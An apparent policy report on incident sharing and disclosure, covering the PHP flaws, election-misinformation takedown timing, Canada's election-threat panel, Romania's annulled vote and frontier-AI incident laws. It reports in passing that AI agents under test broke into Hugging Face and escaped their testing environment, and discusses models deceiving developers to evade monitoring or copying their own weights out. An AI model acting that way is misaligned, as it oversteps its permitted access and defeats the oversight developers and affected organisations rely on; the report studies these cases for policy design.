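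Arghire also reported that mass activity began soon after the release. Attackers can learn from a fix where to look, so even if a flaw stays secret until the fix is released, site owners must then update before attackers reach them. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many site owners spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked.

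The leak seems to support a small club like the Forum's, since every extra person who knows a secret can reveal it. But a small group can also be slow to fix a flaw, as happened with PHP. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, admitted that it had found one of the two flaws in 2024 and that work on it had then stalled for months. The developers could not agree on a fix. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the problem for two years.

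Nobody outside that group knew about the delay, so nobody else could press them to hurry or offer money and staff. The foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for more security work. It might have made that case sooner if it had confidentially told a few of them about the delay.

### A club that can hide its failures

Critics of confidential sharing can point to both parts of the PHP story. Members of a private exchange can put off an expensive repair without embarrassment, and the people exposed to the danger are not included. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an exchange among the six largest developers would have helped the company only if one of them had recognised the agent and decided to contact Hugging Face.

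The Forum's members also have a conflict of interest that PHP's volunteers did not have. They sell competing products and share an interest in avoiding strict regulation. If all six discover that the same safeguard doesn't work, they may prefer to keep that to themselves.

The Forum answers that its exchange is for near misses and early signs of trouble, and that formal reports to the authorities provide the oversight. It keeps the scope narrow because warnings sent to everyone tend to be vague, and the people who could fix the problem may overlook them. It also says it wants to include more companies and share some tools more widely.

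This is a good defence of a private channel, but it relies on the public one working. Lawyers doubted that three US states required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Where the law has gaps like that, a problem can stay among the companies because no rule requires them to report it elsewhere.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic next plan to widen their own role by creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

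The AI companies are modeling their proposed authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies have not yet settled what powers their authority would have, and for now only they would oversee it.

The Forum could address part of the criticism without waiting for a new body or law. It could publish how many warnings its members sent each year, how many came from each company, how long they took to arrive and how many led to a fix. These figures would not help anyone build a weapon or break into a model.

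## Did faster flagging reduce what voters saw?

If the AI companies published how many warnings they exchanged and how many flaws they fixed, outsiders would know how active the exchange was, but not how many attacks it had prevented. The election channels' records have the same gap, and researchers have had several years to try to fill it.

### Four different results

Suppose a fact-checking group reports 100 false posts to a platform before an election, and the platform answers 95 of the reports and removes 80 of the posts. All three numbers could be this high without helping voters, who are better off only if fewer of them saw or believed the posts. Hardly anyone would have seen the posts if the platform removed them within ten minutes, but after two days, almost everyone who was ever going to see them would have done so.

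Nearly all the published figures on election channels count notices, answers or actions. Brazil's electoral court received 16,775 alerts during most of the 2026 campaign, platforms answered all 18 notices from EU flaggers in 2024, and American researchers found visible action on 35% of the links they had shared with platforms in 2020. None of these figures measures how many people saw a post before the platform acted, or how many more would have seen it if the platform had not.

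Seeing a false claim is also different from believing it. A voter may see a post with the wrong poll closing time and ignore it because she knows the right one, while her neighbour may hear the same rumour at work and believe it without ever seeing the post. Most research measures views, or likes and shares as a substitute, because views are easier to measure than beliefs.

### The arithmetic of delay

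In a simple model, the share of views that removing a post prevents depends heavily on how quickly the platform acts. Suppose the number of new views a post gets each minute halves every *h* minutes. Half of its views then come in the first *h* minutes, half of the rest in the next *h*, and so on. If the platform removes the post *t* minutes after publication, it prevents a share of views equal to 2^(−t/h).

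With a half-life of 80 minutes, removal after one hour prevents about 59% of views, removal after two hours 35%, and removal after eight hours less than 2%.

This formula measures time from when the post is published, whereas a legal deadline usually runs from when the platform receives a notice or an order. If nobody spots the post for six hours and the platform then takes the full two hours a deadline allows, it prevents less than 2% of views. Even if it acted as soon as the post was spotted, it would prevent only about 4%. If someone spotted the post after one hour, a platform that took the same two hours to act would prevent 21%.

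In Alder County, the false notice went up at 2:10 p.m., and the partnership flagged it at 2:50, when 71% of its views were still to come. A platform that removed it at 3:10 would have prevented 59% of its views.

Data on illegal content in the EU suggest that detection often takes longer than the platform's response. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 500,000 removals from 2024 and estimated that the average time from posting to removal ranged from six days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube. But most platforms reported a median response time of less than 24 hours after being notified, so much of the delay probably came before any notice. Most of the YouTube cases concerned copyright, and the averages are weak evidence of how fast platforms handle election falsehoods.

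### How quickly attention fades

The 80-minute half-life comes from *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023), which tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets for eleven hours and checked them again after 24. The median tweet had half of its first day's views after 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because some tweets took much longer.

The formula gives the right half-life but does not match how views build up before and after it. It predicts that a tweet will have 16% of its views after 20 minutes, while a larger sample in the same study suggests about 27%. It also predicts almost no views after the first day, but about a third of tweets gained more than 10% in views between the first day and the third. Removing a tweet very early therefore prevents somewhat fewer views than the formula suggests, and removing it very late prevents somewhat more.

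The median tweet in the larger sample had only seven views after half an hour. Election officials worry about posts that reach far more people, and these can keep spreading for longer.

Facebook posts by news publishers also draw engagement for longer. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied about two million posts from 2,551 US news sources around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Posts received 90% of their engagement (likes and other reactions, comments and shares) within 30 hours, which corresponds to a half-life of about nine hours in the formula.

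| Time from posting to removal | Views prevented, typical tweet (half-life 80 minutes) | Engagement prevented, Facebook news post (half-life nine hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59% | 93% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 86% |
| 3 hours | 21% | 79% |
| 8 hours | Under 2% | 54% |
| 24 hours | Almost none | 16% |

If detection takes six hours, a two-hour deadline after that is nearly useless for a typical tweet, but it could still prevent about half of the engagement with a Facebook news post. Other content also fades slowly. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013) found an average half-life of eight hours for news articles and 20 hours for in-depth articles. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) found that viewing of YouTube videos had a half-life of days. A single deadline for every platform, like the one in Brazil's 2022 resolution, will be too slow for some posts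 and stricter than necessary for others.

The formula also assumes that nobody reposts the content after the platform removes it, and it counts every view equally, even though a false poll closing time can't keep someone from voting if they have already voted.

### Stopping a story instead of a post

Removing a post does more good if it also stops copies and new posts on the same subject. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues modelled this in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), using 10.5 million tweets that the Election Integrity Partnership had helped to collect. The tweets came from 454 bursts of activity around false or misleading claims during the 2020 US election.

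For each five-minute step, the model sets the expected number of new posts on a topic at exp(α + βv), where *v* is the topic's "virality" in the previous step. Each new post raises the virality, by more if its author has many followers, and the virality fades as people see the topic too often or move on. The researchers estimated α, β and the rate of fading separately for each burst. They then reran the bursts with various measures in place.

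| Simulated measure | Median fall in posts on the topic |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything on the topic after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut the topic's virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompt users to be more careful, so that they share 10% less | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three incidents | 12.7% |
| Combine modest versions of these measures | 53.3% |

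Under the formula, removing a single tweet after four hours has a benefit of only 12.5%. The model's figure is much higher because people keep posting about a story long after the first post has faded. To achieve that, though, the platform would have to remove everything that matched its search terms, which would probably include news reports and corrections. Flaggers in the United States and Europe mostly reported particular posts, advertisements and accounts, so their results were probably closer to the formula's. The benefit in the model is also much smaller if the platform acts on only a fifth of the bursts.

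In the simulation, slowing a topic's spread, for example by no longer recommending posts about it, worked nearly as well as removing it. A platform can do this before anyone has settled whether the claim is true. It's also easier to reverse if the claim turns out to be accurate, although the people who posted about it would have lost some of their audience in the meantime.

The combined package slowed the spread of 5% of the content and removed only a fifth of that, or 1% of the total. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from measures that don't require flagging each post, such as prompts to all users and bans on repeat offenders.

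These are simulations that nobody has tested by experiment. They cover only Twitter and count posts, not views or beliefs. The researchers also left out the long-running rumours about Dominion voting machines, which were among the most important of that election, because the model was built for short bursts. The paper reports that banning 1,504 accounts cut posts by 30%, but gives a range of 10.2% to 22.7% for the same estimate, so this result can't be right as printed.

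### What labels, removals and bans did

The best evidence on labels comes from X's Community Notes. X shows a user's note on a post only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts between March and June 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that never received one but had spread in the same way before the note appeared.

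In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because the note came late, after about 59% of the views. Faster notes would reduce views further, but if they worked no better than the later ones, even a note attached immediately would cut views by only about 13.5%.

Removal stops all further views of a post, but on Facebook it usually came late. In the three weeks before 4 January 2021, Goldstein and colleagues found 3,843 posts that had disappeared from the news sources' pages. Half had stayed up for at least 21 hours, and they estimated that removal prevented 21% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. After the riot, Facebook announced stricter rules and on 12 January began removing older posts. Judged by the number of removals, that week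 would look like Facebook's most effective, but removing posts more than 30 hours after publication prevented only 0.6% of their expected engagement.

The study probably undercounts Facebook's fastest removals, because the data came from daily checks, which would often miss a post that Facebook removed within a few hours. The researchers also couldn't tell which posts publishers had deleted themselves.

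The researchers found a strong argument for dealing with popular posts first. Only 61 of the 3,843 posts had gone viral, but these received 45% of the engagement and stayed up longer than the rest. In the hour before the typical time of removal, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for other posts. Flaggers are therefore right to sort reports by how far a post has spread, provided they still check posts with little reach that could do serious harm, such as links to a fake voting website.

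Banning an account prevents its future posts, so nobody has to find and report them one by one. After the January 6th riot, Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation then circulated, both from the banned accounts and from people who had followed them. The study could not measure how much of the fall the bans had caused, because the riot changed what people were posting at the same time. Many other people who had spread misinformation left Twitter without being banned.

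Bans also restrict the most speech, and researchers disagree about whether they work. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* cites studies in which banned users moved to less regulated platforms and saw more radical material there.

### Copies on other platforms

Individual posts can move to other platforms too. In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) examined 1,149 political tweets that Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021. Twitter had labelled 303 of them and taken stronger action against another 16, usually by stopping people from liking, replying to or retweeting them. It left the other 830 alone.

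Twitter usually blocked the tweets within an hour, which stopped them from spreading further there. But on average, people posted the blocked messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit more often than the labelled or untouched ones. The Reddit communities where the blocked messages appeared had more than five times as many subscribers as those where the others appeared. On Instagram, however, the blocked messages received the least engagement.

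The labelled tweets spread further on Twitter than the unlabelled ones. Twitter probably labelled the tweets that were most likely to spread anyway, so this doesn't prove that labels backfire. The comparison between platforms has the same problem, and the study covers only 16 blocked tweets. The study does show that a message can circulate widely on other platforms even when one platform limits its spread, which supports tracing a rumour across platforms and flagging it to all of them at once.

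### Warning voters in advance

Warning voters before they see a false claim avoids the problem of delay. An election office could tell people in October that the polls close at 8 p.m. and that they should ignore any post announcing an earlier time. This would not require platforms to find or remove anything.

The evidence here is less direct. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite experiments in which encouraging people to think about accuracy made them 10% to 20% better at recognising false information. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) tested 40 combinations of measures on Facebook Messenger, with 7,498 users in Kenya and 7,794 in Nigeria. But that experiment was about COVID-19 and measured what people intended to share. A person who shares more carefully may still believe a false polling notice, and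 a general prompt is different from a specific warning by an election office.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement by the American Psychological Association, suggests that changing platforms and laws could be more effective than measures aimed at individuals. It adds that the latter pose less risk to free expression and depend less on technology companies' willingness to help. The second advantage matters in an election because a clerk can warn voters without the platforms' cooperation.

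### Outside audits in Brazil

Brazilian researchers have checked whether platforms kept their promises to the country's electoral court, the TSE. NetLab, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that Meta approved at least 21 Facebook advertisements containing electoral disinformation between 26 June and 31 July 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*. Meta also approved all ten false election advertisements that the campaign group Global Witness then submitted as a test.

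The research institute INCT.DD monitored the memoranda that platforms had signed that year. According to Global Voices, the institute found weaknesses in how the platforms checked facts, how fast they processed reports and how much they disclosed.

NetLab carried out a larger audit for the first round of the 2026 election. Brazilian rules ban paid electoral advertising online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. *Big techs descumprem regras eleitorais no dia da votação, diz estudo* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that NetLab found 568 advertisements running unlawfully on Meta's services, as well as 18 electoral advertisements active on Kwai and one on Google on voting day. The rules also generally exclude candidates' official accounts from recommendations, but TikTok had recommended 18 videos by candidates and YouTube 17. NetLab found no such recommendations on Instagram.

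Another six advertisements on Meta's services were much more serious. Melo also reported that they imitated the TSE and told people they could vote remotely if they were ill, had trouble getting around or faced heavy rain. Some led to websites that asked for the voter's taxpayer number. Anyone who believed the advertisements might have stayed at home and given personal data to criminals. A false offer of voting by phone had already circulated on WhatsApp in 2020, so Meta had six years' notice of this kind of fraud.

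Google responded that a single advertisement proved its prevention was working. Meta said the sample did not reflect the scale of its efforts, and TikTok said it had removed 348,963 videos in Brazil between June and September for breaking its rules on elections, misinformation and misleading AI content.

NetLab counted failures and TikTok counted removals, so neither figure gives a success rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many unlawful items each platform carried, including those nobody found. They would also need to know how many people saw each item, because six fake TSE advertisements with 50 views each are a much smaller problem than one with a million views.

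Even the basic records were unreliable. NetLab found advertisements that were listed as inactive in Meta's public library but active in the company's data tool. On Kwai, the end dates of another 45 advertisements appeared to have been moved to voting day, but NetLab could not fully confirm this because the platform's exported files did not match its own library.

### The records that would settle it

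By rough arithmetic, the American flags may have had only a small effect in 2020. Of the links that researchers had shared with platforms, 13% were no longer available and 21% carried a label. Suppose that every link had the same audience, that each removal prevented 21% of views, as Facebook's removals did for engagement, and that each label cut views by 5.5%, as Community Notes did. Flagging would then have prevented about 4% of all views of those posts.

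That estimate borrows figures from other platforms and periods, so the true number could be several times larger or smaller. It also counts every removal and label as a result of the flags, although platforms would have acted on some of the posts anyway. The most useful cases also don't show up in an average. Removing one phishing site within minutes could protect hundreds of people from identity theft but hardly change the total number of views.

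Platforms could replace this guesswork with records they already hold. Truong and colleagues recommend that the EU's public database of moderation decisions include when each item was published, when the platform detected it or received notice of it, and when it was removed. They also want the database to include measures of reach, such as views and shares, and a way to recognise repeat offenders without revealing who they are.

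For election flags, researchers would also need the number of views in each hour before and after the platform acted, and a list of copies that appeared later. They would need the same data for similar posts that nobody flagged and for flagged posts that the platform left up. They could then compare, for example, posts that happened to reach reviewers during a busy hour with posts that arrived when the queue was short. If the posts were otherwise alike, the difference in later views would show the effect of speed, without anyone having to leave a false polling notice online as an experiment.

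Access to data has become harder in one respect, because Meta has closed CrowdTangle, the tool Goldstein and colleagues used to track public posts. "Transparency under threat", by NetLab UFRJ, examines its replacement, the Meta Content Library. In Brazil, though, the compliance plan that X (2026) filed with the TSE already provides for a consolidated report to the court, which could include better figures.

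Researchers could not tell from platform data alone whether anyone missed a vote. They would have to ask voters what they believed, ideally within a day or two. In Alder County, they could ask people when they thought the polls closed and compare the answers with those from a similar county where the false notice had not spread.

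## Who declares an incident, and at what threshold?

A fact-checker can flag a false polling notice without anyone declaring an emergency, but warning the whole country that someone is attacking its election may itself change the result. Someone has to judge when a threat is serious enough to justify that warning, and in 2019 Canada gave the job to five civil servants.

### Canada's panel of five

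The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* named the five officials by post: the Clerk of the Privy Council (who heads the civil service), the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. The protocol applied only in the caretaker period around an election, when ministers are expected to act with restraint. A minister who announced mid-campaign that a foreign state was helping the opposition would look self-interested.

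Canada's security agencies briefed the panel regularly. If an agency learned of interference, it normally told the affected candidate or party directly. The panel then decided whether to tell the public, which it could do only if one incident, or several together, threatened "Canada's ability to have a free and fair election". Members considered the harm to voters, the harm to the election's credibility, and how confident officials were in the evidence. Before going public, the panel told the prime minister, the other main party leaders and Elections Canada, the agency that runs the vote. The leaders all got the same briefing, and a public statement followed immediately.

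The false notice in Alder County would never have reached this panel, because Elections Canada handles false voting times and places. The panel dealt with things like a foreign state secretly spreading lies about a party leader's private life.

### Silence in 2019 and 2021

The panel made no announcement in either election. James Judd reviewed the first election, and the Government of Canada's *Findings and recommendations* summarises his conclusions. He found that no threat had met the threshold, and he wanted to keep the threshold high and have members continue to decide by consensus. He also wanted the protocol to start before the campaign, because interference begins before then. The government refused because it thought ministers should remain responsible outside the caretaker period.

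Morris Rosenberg was more critical in the Government of Canada's *Report on the assessment of the 2021 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, calling the standard "quite vague". During the 2021 campaign, the panel discussed many hypothetical scenarios but agreed on only one that would justify an announcement. Members took consensus to mean unanimity, so any one of them could block a warning. Two of the five also had to travel abroad during the campaign.

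Rosenberg also found a flaw in the directive's wording, which made an incident's impact on the election the ultimate test. Nobody can measure in a five-week campaign how many people saw a falsehood or changed their vote because of it. Officials could be certain that a foreign state was spreading lies and still be unable to show that the threshold had been met. He recommended treating actual or potential impact as one consideration among several.

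The people Rosenberg interviewed disagreed about whether to warn the public of smaller incidents. For example, voters in a single constituency might receive emails threatening them if they support the wrong candidate. This would hardly endanger a national election, but it could keep those voters at home. Supporters of a warning thought people would trust the government less if they learned about the threats only after voting. Opponents thought any official announcement can damage trust or sway the result, so it should be a last resort. American officials faced a similar case in 2020, when Iran sent threatening emails to Democratic voters. They held a press conference about the emails 13 days before the vote. Rosenberg suggested that the head of a security agency could give warnings about smaller incidents, so that nobody mistook them for a verdict on the whole election.

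Michael Chong, a Conservative member of Parliament, argued in his submission to the later public inquiry that the panel lacked independence (Chong, 2024). He also argued that there was no consensus on the standard of proof or on whether the threshold applied to one constituency or the whole country.

Before Canada's 2021 federal election, media outlets with known or suspected ties to China published misleading stories about the Conservatives and one of their candidates, Kenny Chiu. The *Final Report* (2025) of the Foreign Interference Commission, led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, found a "reasonable possibility" that the stories had affected the result in Chiu's constituency. The commission could not establish more than that because votes are secret. Interference did not decide who governed. The Liberals won 160 seats and the Conservatives 119, and the Conservatives accepted that they would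 have lost anyway.

If the threshold concerned the whole election, the panel was right to stay silent. Its silence was supposed to protect public trust, but Canadians later learned about the interference through incomplete media reports, and Hogue thought the resulting loss of trust was perhaps the greatest harm of all. According to CTV News' *Five areas Canada's foreign interference commissioner says needs more investigation*, however, she said in 2024 that the government was right to set a high threshold, since constant alarms would help a foreign state discredit Canadian democracy. She called the tension between this risk and the public's wish to know a "paradox".

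The fifth volume of the Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report* recommends that the government explain the panel and its criteria to the public before an incident occurs. It also recommends that the government consider letting the panel take milder steps than a national announcement. The government should also consider adding a respected person from outside government to the panel, partly because few Canadians had heard of the officials who might have to warn them of a threat to their election.

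### Smaller warnings in 2025

For the April 2025 election, officials held five weekly media briefings, the first of their kind, according to the Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*. The panel could now release information in a routine briefing without declaring that the election was under threat. When Chinese-linked posts about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, drew a lot of attention on WeChat, officials publicly described the operation on 7 April and attributed it to China. They spoke only in general terms about a network of websites repeating Russian state media, because few people were reading the sites and naming them might have attracted more visitors.

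The case of Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate in Toronto, was harder. In December 2024, Chinese authorities had offered a reward for his arrest, and an online campaign against him continued during the election. At the 31 March briefing, officials discussed this type of intimidation without naming him, to protect his privacy and avoid spreading the attacks. On 17 April the panel concluded that the incidents did not threaten a free and fair election, even in Tay's constituency, but that enough had accumulated to warrant telling the public. Officials named him on 21 April, a week before election day and the last day of advance voting, by which time many people had already voted.

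In testimony on openparliament.ca, panel members have since described acting before an incident reaches the threshold as "an important change in focus". Besides the briefings, officials spoke to parties, foreign diplomats and platforms, including Tencent and Meta. The platform conversations raise the same worries about informal pressure as the American ones did, though the panel later published which companies officials met and why.

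The attempt to add an outside member failed because it needed the agreement of all the party and Senate leaders consulted, and they did not all agree. The panel had written to them on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks before the campaign began.

Canada has now replaced the protocol. Under the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, the panel leads the government's whole response, from warning a candidate to making diplomatic complaints. It is supposed to have an outside member but can work without one. The threshold for the panel's own public announcements is still high, partly because, according to the Government of Canada's *Keeping Canada’s Election Free and Fair*, they could unintentionally influence the vote. CIGI's *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late* points out that the basic idea has not changed.

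The new directive is worse in one respect. It drops the requirement for an independent report after each election, under which Judd and Rosenberg wrote theirs, and requires only that the panel report on its own decisions.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's authorities acted late and much more drastically. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents that described coordinated promotion of Georgescu on TikTok, undisclosed payments to influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. The court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in it.

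A warning in mid-November would have let voters take the evidence into account. By December the only choices left were to accept a result the court considered tainted or to throw out more than nine million votes. The few notices that fact-checkers had sent TikTok through the EU's Rapid Response System were not enough to decide between them.

The evidence was also hard to check because the documents mostly gave the agencies' conclusions, with little of the underlying data. Later that month the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu, which complicated the account of foreign manipulation. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders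 cannot verify it. Many of Georgescu's supporters concluded that the establishment had cancelled a result it disliked.

Waiting usually produces better evidence but leaves less time to use it. Canada's original directive partly eased this problem by requiring an announcement to cover only what officials knew and what people could do to protect themselves, so officials did not have to identify the culprit first. The same approach would have suited Hugging Face in July 2026, when it knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems but not whose agent it was.

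### What the AI laws count as an incident

Reporting an AI incident to a regulator is a much smaller step than making a national announcement. It does not sway voters or cancel anything, so the threshold can be lower. But current laws mostly require reports only after serious harm has occurred.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
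- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The law uses this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

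Only the last of these clearly covers a near miss. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, which helps explain why California said it did not meet the state's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act uses very similar definitions but a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and Illinois's similar SB 315 also takes effect at the start of that year. The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could uncover incidents that a company missed or chose not to report, but probably months later.

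In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. These range from two to 15 days depending on severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

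| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another public safety agency if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days |

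The Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers actual harm, such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, which developers must report within five days. This broader definition comes closer to catching an escape before anyone is hurt.

California and the EU also treat unreleased models differently, which matters because much of the trouble in 2026 began in testing. California's definitions do not depend on whether the public can use a model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so they less clearly cover an incident that occurs while an unreleased model is being tested.

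None of the American laws puts an official in charge of containing an incident, though California requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for responding to critical safety incidents. The European Commission has more power, since it can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal would stop people from buying access to the model, but it would not stop an agent already running on someone else's server.

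In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) compared the EU and Californian rules with their own criteria for escalating an incident and found three ways the rules could miss something serious. Rules that require confirmed harm fail when the developer can see the danger but not its effects, as when a company knows that thieves have copied its model but not what they later do with it. Rules that treat each incident separately miss harm that builds up gradually, such as large-scale manipulation. And some definitions are too legalistic to apply quickly. One EU trigger depends on whether an incident infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer on a night shift would struggle to judge.

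### Notice within 24 hours

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a stricter system for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document.

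Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help someone without expert training attack an electricity substation, and then discovers that a user is getting that kind of help. The claim now looks false, so the company must tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the power supply hasn't been disrupted. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and investigate the cause, with access to the model and its documents. It could then order all relevant companies to fix the same weakness.

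Ortega took these features from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on how serious it is. One plant had to report in 2024 because a containment system had been out of action for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. The rules were clear enough that nobody had to debate whether disaster had been plausible. Ortega thinks the OECD's broader definition of an AI hazard lacks this clarity, because it covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, and staff without the right expertise may not know what is plausible.

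The proposal would catch near misses that the state laws leave out, but it has several weaknesses:

- Companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, because every claim creates something to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each document before release and insist on some broad claims.
- He doesn't settle how much an event must weaken a claim. With companies investigating tens of thousands of episodes by September 2026, a loose standard would bury the agency in reports, while a strict one would bring back the vagueness he wants to avoid.
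- The system covers only models that the public can use. A model under test, like those that broke into Hugging Face, would have no national security case to contradict. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write one for internal systems too, and after 2026 that seems essential.

The agency would also need a way to act. Ortega points out that aviation authorities closed American airspace within an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center. They could do that because pilots already took instructions from air traffic controllers. No agency has a comparable connection to the computers that run AI agents, so an early report alone would not be enough.

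### Plans agreed in advance

Mengesha writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies specify when a company will add safeguards or hold back a model, but include little about what cloud providers, power companies and governments should do if those measures fail. These organisations might first discuss the problem with one another during a crisis.

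Mengesha blames incentives, because a company that pays for emergency staff and drills bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave a company free to negotiate later. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know how close disaster was, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

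The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible crises, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. One scenario might be a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the threat is. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. If a cloud provider planned to wait for the developer's instructions while the developer expected the provider to shut the servers down on its own, they could find out before a crisis. The authority could keep the plans confidential so that attackers could not study them.

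Canada's experience supports this part of the argument. Its panel rehearsed scenarios and learned how rarely its members would agree to make an announcement. Before the 2025 election, it also practised with the election agency. But Canada's government could tell five officials to attend, while Mengesha's proposal depends on persuading competing companies to take part. Mengesha suggests rewards such as access to public computing power, and bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

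The bonds could backfire, because a company that loses money for ignoring its trigger has a good reason to choose one that will almost never be met. The authority would need the power to reject weak triggers, which would make the registry look more like regulation than an exchange of plans.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, proposes giving governments emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Governments could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to strict transparency and limits set by the courts. Automatic triggers avoid the delay of getting five people to agree. However, someone still has to establish that the conditions exist, and a badly written trigger could quickly shut down a harmless system.

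### Incidents that cross borders

An escaped agent can enter computers in several countries within minutes, before any one government knows how far it has spread. Gomez and Machado offer eight tests, applied in order, for deciding when to involve other countries:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope, and not, for example, a military matter?
3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer losing control? If so, escalate at once.
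4. Should it be judged alone or as part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Will irreversible harm reach beyond the country where it started?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share? If so, alert them.

The Hugging Face breach would probably pass the third test, because OpenAI's models had escaped their testing environment. Other governments would have heard about it before anyone had measured the damage. But Gomez and Machado concede that there is still no good definition of losing control. If every brief escape in testing counts, governments will receive many urgent messages about minor incidents. The eighth test requires only an alert, which would suit most of those cases better.

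Messages between Washington and Beijing would be the hardest to send. After President Trump's visit to Beijing, China announced that the two governments would begin a dialogue on AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, suggests adding a voluntary channel for urgent technical notices about problems such as malfunctions, stolen models and loss of control. The State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the American end, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end.

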